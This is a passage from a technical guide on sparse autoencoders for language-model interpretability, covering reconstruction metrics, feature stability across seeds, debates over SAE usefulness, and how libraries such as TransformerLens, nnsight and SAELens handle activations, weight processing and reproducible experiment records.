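weights, or about 537 million. All 36 layers need about 19.3 billion, which is more than twice as many as the model itself has. At 16 bits per weight, that is about 39 gigabytes for the full set but only 1.1 gigabytes for one layer. A study of one feature can therefore run on modest hardware if it loads only the SAE it needs.

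Circuit tracing usually needs transcoders at every layer, so Google DeepMind suggests a width of 16k as an alternative to 262k. A full set for Gemma 3 4B has about 2.9 billion weights at 16k and 46 billion at 262k, excluding skip connections.

### What the quality figures measure

Two figures commonly describe how well an SAE reconstructs activations. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares its squared error with the error from always predicting the average activation $\bar{x}$:

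$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

Variance explained is 1 minus the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Delta loss measures how much the model's next-token loss rises when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. An SAE with a low FVU can still damage predictions if its error falls in a direction that later layers rely on.

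McDougall and colleagues found consistently higher delta loss for residual-stream SAEs than for attention or MLP SAEs, even though FVU was about the same. One plausible reason is that an error in the residual stream affects everything the model has computed so far, whereas an error in a sublayer's output affects only one addition to it. Delta loss is therefore a poor way to choose between sites, though it can help choose between SAEs at the same site.

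Reconstruction scores from different papers are hard to compare because the papers use different measures. If activations averaged zero and every error were a tenth as long as its activation, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) would be 0.01, but Qian and Scherrer's fidelity measure would be 0.90. Scores also depend on the evaluation text. atawfeek reports that Chanin's layer 7 SAE, run on the base model it was trained on, had a variance explained of 0.19 on passages of 1,024 tokens. Only 0.1% of the tokens accounted for 88% of the squared error, and leaving them out raised the variance explained to 0.90. A test on seven short texts had not revealed the problem.

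Neither figure shows whether the features are meaningful. Automatic interpretability scores are meant to measure this. One language model describes a feature from example texts, and a model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active. Smith and colleagues warn that a plain average of these scores can mislead, because a few uninterpretable features may be active on a large share of tokens. They recommend also weighting the scores by how often each feature is active. McDougall and colleagues state that there is no consensus on a reliable measure of SAE quality. A good score is a reason to try an SAE, but a claim about French still has to be tested on French text.

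### Whether a feature returns with another seed

Even an SAE with good scores may contain features that another training run would not produce. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with different random seeds and found that only 30% of features had a counterpart in another run for SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP sublayer of Llama 3 8B, and 42% for SAEs with 32,768 features on Pythia 160M. When they compared nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still appeared in none of the other eight.

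Gerasimov and colleagues got a more encouraging result by training 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 that contained a match. The average share was about 0.75, but it varied widely between features. While 52% of features had a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, about 10% had a match in at most 5%.

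The 30% and 75% figures can't be compared directly because Llama 3 8B is much larger than GPT-2, the SAEs were trained on activations from different sites, and the Llama dictionary was eight times as wide. Width probably explains part of the gap, because Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider SAEs when they varied width on Pythia 160M.

The matching rules also differ, so a sharing rate is hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced it. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder directions, whereas Paulo and Belrose require the encoder and decoder vectors to identify the same counterpart, with both similarities at 0.7 or more. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, applied both kinds of rule to the same TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. Fewer than 10% of features passed the decoder-only rule, and fewer than 2% passed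 the stricter rule.

Individual unstable features seem to matter little. Gerasimov and colleagues set random groups of stable and unstable features to zero, using four times as many unstable ones because those are active less often. Removing the unstable features still affected reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones. Many unstable features responded to surface patterns such as word fragments.

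Taken together, unstable features still cover much the same region of activation space from one seed to the next. Gerasimov and colleagues tested a possible explanation on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of them confined to a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions can describe the same plane, and each SAE learned a different set. The experiment shows one way instability can arise, but it doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a language model has this cause.

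The activation rule and the amount of training also affect stability. At similar L0 on GPT-2, 3.4% of JumpReLU features were unstable, compared with 9.8% for TopK. This slightly favours JumpReLU, which Gemma Scope 2 uses, over TopK, which Qwen-Scope uses. The older ReLU autoencoders were the most stable but reconstructed activations less well. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of TopK features remained unstable after 10 billion tokens.

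At its four fully covered layers, Gemma Scope 2 includes extra seeds for one combination of width and L0, so researchers can check a feature with little extra work. If they have found a French feature in that setting, they can look for the most similar decoder direction in another seed's SAE, check that it is active on the same sentences, and then remove it to see whether this harms the model's French as removing the original feature did. If no single feature matches, they can remove the directions of several French-responsive features together in each SAE and compare the effects. A consistent result would support a claim about how the model represents French, but not about one numbered feature.

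This check isn't possible with the 2024 Gemma Scope SAEs. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that all of these SAEs started from the same seed, so similar features at different layers may partly reflect that shared start.

### Whether SAEs are useful

A repeatable feature may still be less useful than a simpler method. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of basic SAE research, partly because of an experiment by Smith and colleagues on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They tried to detect harmful requests, including some disguised with jailbreaks absent from training. Their baseline was a linear probe, which learns one weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. It scored 0.999 on the new jailbreaks, where 1 means that it ranks every harmful request above every harmless one.

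Probes using a single SAE feature did much worse. Probes using about 20 features could fit the training examples but did not transfer as well to the new jailbreaks. When Smith and colleagues trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, the score on new jailbreaks fell by 0.048, so the SAE had discarded some relevant information. The sparse probes may also have failed because harmful intent does not correspond to any small set of features.

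The team changed its priorities partly because other groups had also reported negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. One task alone would not have been enough. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that SAE probes sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement.

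More recent results are mixed. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) reports a gain of 0.303 over a dense-vector baseline when matching material between the proof assistants Lean 4 and HOL Light. But on seven programming languages, the difference from that baseline ranged from −0.058 to +0.007, and a string-based baseline beat the SAE on all seven.

Readable descriptions are not enough to justify trusting a feature either. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Heap and colleagues (2025) showed that SAEs can yield plausible automatic explanations even for transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing from text. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated this control with GPT-2 and again found features with high interpretability scores. But most features from the random model did not reappear with a new seed, so the seed check revealed a problem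 that was not apparent from the descriptions.

SAEs are most useful when researchers do not yet know what to look for. A linear probe needs labelled examples of a chosen concept, whereas an SAE can reveal a pattern nobody thought to label. Smith and colleagues found an SAE feature for question marks that separated their harmful and harmless prompts, and so discovered that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data before the main comparison, which also helped the linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues were able to find similar flaws with simpler methods, so SAEs are a convenient way to find them but not the only one.

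*Qwen-Scope* goes further and presents SAEs as tools for model development. It describes using them to compare benchmarks, classify toxic text, and train models to avoid repetition and unwanted changes of language. In one example, a Qwen3 model began mixing Chinese into an English answer. The Qwen Team found a strongly active Chinese-language feature, and suppressing it removed the Chinese. A single example cannot show how often this works, or whether a simpler steering vector would work as well. Researchers making a similar claim should compare the two methods on the same prompts.

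## Running the experiment: TransformerLens, nnsight and what to record

Removing a French feature, or comparing it with a steering vector, means changing activations while the model runs. Ordinary code for running a model returns only the final output, so researchers use libraries that give access to the layers in between. The two main libraries are TransformerLens and nnsight. They can produce different activations from the same weights and sentence, sometimes different enough that an SAE feature is active in one library and inactive in the other.

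### How each library reaches the activations

Versions 1 and 2 of TransformerLens loaded every model's weights into the library's own transformer implementation, HookedTransformer. Hook points therefore had the same names in GPT-2 and Llama, and code for one usually worked on the other. But developers had to adapt each new architecture to HookedTransformer by hand, and any mistake produced a model slightly different from the original. For example, TransformerLens' *Releases* list a correction to Llama's position embeddings in version 2.15.1, so Llama activations from earlier versions may not match later ones.

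Larson (2026) announced the opposite design in *TransformerLens 3.0* on 17 April 2026. The new class, TransformerBridge, runs the original Hugging Face model. An adapter for each architecture locates the embedding, attention, MLP and normalisation parts and attaches hook points with uniform names. The bridge launched with support for 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, up from roughly two dozen model families at the time of version 2.0. A test suite compares each adapter's outputs with the Hugging Face model's. Support for hybrid architectures was still a proof of concept, so anyone planning to use Qwen3.5 or Olmo Hybrid should check the compatibility list first.

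Old code still runs on TransformerLens version 3, but the next major version will remove HookedTransformer, according to the project's *Model Tables*. After that, anyone rerunning an older study will have to install the version its author used, which is only possible if the author recorded it.

nnsight works on any PyTorch model and leaves its code alone. The researcher opens a block of Python and reads or overwrites the output of any part of the model inside it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built the library around what they call an intervention graph. nnsight recorded the researcher's operations as a graph and joined it to the model's own computation, with "getter" links that take a value out and "setter" links that put one back. The joined graph could not contain a loop, so an experiment could not use layer 20's output to change layer 10 in the same pass. The documentation for nnsight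 0.8.4, dated 23 November 2026, describes the process more simply: the researcher writes the steps in the order the model reaches them, and nnsight runs each step at that moment.

nnsight keeps each model's native names, so the same place is "transformer.h[6]" in GPT-2 and "model.layers[6]" in Llama. A companion library from NDIF, nnterp, adds one set of names for all of them.

Adding "remote=True" to the same nnsight code runs the experiment on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large models loaded and shares them among many researchers. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed it for models as large as Llama 3.1 405B. The available models can change, so it is worth checking that NDIF hosts the right one before planning a study. Remote users also depend on NDIF's copy of the weights and choice of precision, and should record both.

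A European pilot shows what remote work is like in practice. Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *eDIF*, gave 16 researchers access to an NDIF-compatible cluster in May and June 2025. It mainly hosted GPT-2 Small and two Llama models fine-tuned by DeepSeek, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Users rated it highly, but some runs stopped partway and activations took a long time to download. The size of the files makes this unsurprising. A 70B Llama model has 80 layers and residual-stream vectors of 8,192 numbers, so saving every layer for 100,000 tokens at two bytes per number takes

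$$2 \times 80 \times 8{,}192 \times 100{,}000 \approx 131 \text{ billion bytes}$$

or 131 gigabytes. One layer takes 1.6 gigabytes. It is better to settle on the layer with a small sample first.

SAELens loads released SAEs. According to SAELens, these SAEs accept activations from any source, including TransformerLens, nnsight and plain Hugging Face code. For Gemma 3, SAELens' *Usage Guide* pairs them with the TransformerLens bridge, through an interface still labelled beta. For GPT-2 and Gemma 2, the guide recommends the older HookedTransformer as more mature, although TransformerLens plans to remove it.

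The newest option is interp-engine, which Neuronpedia released on 31 August 2026 and built on vLLM, a fast engine for running language models. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) describes its 34 standard hook points, which work across architectures from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. In Neuronpedia's own benchmarks, it processed DeepSeek-V4-Flash at more than 40 times the rate of Hugging Face's library. Neuronpedia also compared its outputs with those of other interpretability libraries on more than 50 models and found errors in some of the others, which is a good reason to run important measurements through two libraries.

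For most projects the choice is fairly easy. TransformerLens suits circuit work on GPT-2 or Pythia because its uniform access to every attention head saves time. SAELens with the TransformerLens bridge suits a Gemma Scope 2 study. nnsight is better for unusual architectures and models too large to run locally, and interp-engine is better for collecting activations in bulk.

### Weight processing

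By default, HookedTransformer changed a model's weights as it loaded them. The changes make some analyses easier and leave the model's predictions the same, apart from rounding, but they alter the numbers inside. Version 3 keeps the raw weights unless the researcher calls "enable_compatibility_mode()", which TransformerLens provides for anyone who needs the old behaviour. It applies four changes:

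| Setting | What it does | What it alters |
|---|---|---|
| fold_ln | moves the learned scale and shift of each normalisation step into the next weights | activations just after normalisation |
| center_writing_weights | makes everything added to the residual stream average zero across its entries | the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs |
| center_unembed | subtracts the average over the vocabulary from the final matrix | raw output scores (logits), but not probabilities |
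| fold_value_biases | moves a constant from each attention head into a shared bias | the outputs of individual heads |

Centring matters most for SAEs on GPT-2. The model can't detect it because GPT-2 applies LayerNorm before each sublayer, and LayerNorm begins by subtracting the average anyway:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(x)+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the entries of $x$, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned scale and shift. For example, if a residual stream has only three entries, (3, 1, 2), their average is 2, so centring turns it into (1, −1, 0). LayerNorm gives the same result for both vectors.

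An SAE encoder has no such protection. If a feature's encoder direction is (1, 0, 0), it reads 3 from the raw vector and 1 from the centred one. With a JumpReLU threshold of 2, the feature is active in one library and silent in the other. For any encoder direction $w$, the reading changes by $\mu$ times the sum of the direction's entries:

$$w \cdot (x - \mu\mathbf{1}) = w \cdot x - \mu \sum_i w_i$$

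Some features will hardly move and others will move a lot, so a few plausible-looking features do not show that the setting is right.

Gemma, Llama and Qwen use RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean. Centring would change their predictions, so TransformerLens skips it for these models, and it is a problem only for GPT-2 and Pythia. Folding can still cause problems in the newer models, for instance when a transcoder reads its input just after normalisation.

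SAELens' usage guide advises loading models without processing, because most SAEs were trained on raw activations. The GPT-2 SAEs need more care. OpenAI's sample code for its own set turns centring off, but the sample code on the Hugging Face card *GPT2 Small OAI v5 32k resid post SAEs*, which offers the same SAEs repackaged for SAELens, leaves it on. The two examples therefore pass different vectors to the same SAE, which is harmless only if the SAE subtracts the average itself.

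*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) provides the other common set. Bloom released it with a TransformerLens tutorial when the library still centred by default, so these SAEs probably expect centred activations. Running some text with and without centring will settle it. For the layer 8 SAE, the correct setting should come close to Bloom's published L0 of 65 and variance explained of 93%.

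### Other ways to get a different number

The start-of-sequence token is easy to overlook. nnsight's documentation runs GPT-2 on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and gets activations at ten positions, one per token. HookedTransformer adds a start token by default and gets eleven. "Position 5" is then a different token in each run, and in HookedTransformer every token of the text can attend to a start token that the other run lacks. Chat models can end up with two start tokens if the chat template already contains one and the tokeniser adds another. For released SAEs, the setting is in the SAE's metadata under "prepend_bos", as SAELens' *Releases* (2025) show.

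The start token can also distort averages. Suppose an SAE has 50 active features on each of nine ordinary tokens and 500 on the start token. The average L0 is 95 across all ten tokens, but 50 without the start token. One of the SAELens examples leaves the first position out of its L0 calculation, and a paper should state whether it does the same.

Library updates can also change the shape of the data. The current nnsight documentation treats the output of a GPT-2 or Llama layer as a single tensor, indexed by prompt, token and vector entry. The SAELens guide's nnsight example takes item 0 of a Gemma 2 layer's output, which is correct if the layer returns a list whose first item is that tensor. If the layer returns the tensor directly, item 0 is the first prompt. The code then drops all the other prompts without an error message, but printing the shape once will reveal the mistake.

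Numerical precision matters more in mixture-of-experts models than in dense ones, where a small rounding error usually stays small. A mixture-of-experts model uses scores to pick a few experts for each token. When two scores are nearly tied, a tiny error can select a different expert and change the layer's whole output. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a half-precision test of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, in which the absolute logit error relative to the original model had a standard deviation of about 0.002. An error of that size changes the ratio between two tokens' probabilities by about 0.2%, which is too small to explain a large effect but enough to reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens. Leaving the weights unprocessed, as version 3 already does, and using higher precision both help.

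The last choice concerns how to remove a feature. The simple method replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction minus the feature, which also removes everything the SAE failed to capture. With Bloom's layer 8 SAE, GPT-2's loss rises from 3.3 to 3.45 before anyone has removed a feature. SAELens can add the reconstruction error back, through a setting called "use_error_term". The model then receives

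$$x' = x - f_i(x)\,d_i$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the feature's activation and $d_i$ its decoder column, so any change in the output comes from that feature alone. A French test should use this setting. Without it, poor reconstruction may harm French more than English and pass for an effect of the feature. Even this differs from the method of Deng and colleagues, who removed everything along the feature's direction, including what other features contributed to it.

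### The first sanity check

Before looking for a French feature, it is worth checking that the SAE behaves as its makers reported. A commenter on Bloom's release used nnsight to evaluate the SAEs for layers 1 and 7, and got a similar L0 but a much higher loss than reported when the reconstructions replaced the real activations. The commenter had checked that nnsight and TransformerLens gave the same activations, so the activations were not the cause.

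The two then worked through the differences between their setups. Bloom's formula for variance explained had not subtracted the mean, though correcting it barely changed the result. The commenter had counted live features on only 8,192 tokens, too few for features that are active on less than one token in a thousand. Switching to Bloom's training text, OpenWebText, improved the reconstruction error but left the loss at layer 1 very high. A third researcher got numbers closer to Bloom's, which suggested padding and tokenisation as possible causes. When Bloom tested one of the commenter's SAEs, it also scored badly until Bloom adjusted for the decoder bias, which some SAEs subtract from the activation before encoding it. Reproducing an SAE's scores therefore requires matching these details as well as the activations.

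A sensible check on a Gemma Scope 2 SAE has three parts:

1. Run a few sentences through the library and through plain Hugging Face code at the same precision. The logits should agree up to rounding.
2. Measure L0 on about 10,000 tokens, leaving out padding and the start token, and compare it with the value in the SAE's config.json file. The text should resemble the SAE's training text, which for the chat models means chat responses. A measured L0 of 45 against a listed 50 is probably a difference in text. A value of 400 almost certainly means the wrong activations.
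3. Measure the fraction of variance unexplained and compare it with a published figure that uses the same formula. If there is none for that file, compare two libraries. It also helps to run the SAE on the layers just before and after its own: if one of them reconstructs better, the layer numbering is probably off by one.

### A record for one experiment

The record below is for a test of whether one feature in Gemma 3 4B's chat model responds to French. The commit hashes, checksum and measured values come from the run.

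| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Feature 1234 is more active on French sentences than on their translations |
| Model | google/gemma-3-4b-it, with the full commit hash |
| Precision | bfloat16 for the model, float32 for the SAE |
| Tokeniser | same repository and commit; each sentence is a user message in the chat template; exactly one start token; no padding |
| Libraries | TransformerLens 3.1.0; exact versions of SAELens, Transformers and PyTorch in an attached lock file |
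| Weight processing | none; compatibility mode off |
| Hook point | blocks.17.hook_out, formerly blocks.17.hook_resid_post; layers count from zero |
| SAE | google/gemma-scope-2-4b-it, resid_post/layer_17_width_16k_l0_medium, with the full commit hash |
| Text | 100 French sentences and translations into nine languages, as a file with a checksum |
| Measure | average activation over sentence tokens, excluding the template |
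| Intervention | feature set to zero at every sentence token, error term on |
| Seeds | 0 for choosing the sentences; the SAE's training seed if the release gives it |
| Hardware | GPU model and number of GPUs |
| Sanity check | measured L0 beside the config.json value; variance unexplained beside the reference value; number of tokens |

The SAE entry gives a repository and path because library nicknames vary. This collection is "gemma-scope-2-4b-it-res" in the SAELens guide but "gemma-scope-2-4b-it-resid_post" in the model card by McDougall and colleagues. The card's code loads the SAE with a three-part command that SAELens version 6 has deprecated but still accepts.

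Version numbers also go out of date quickly. In May 2026, depscope's *transformer-lens* page listed 3.1.0, but a new project should start from the latest release. After the first results, it is best to keep the same versions until the study is finished, and to repeat the sanity check if anything has to change.
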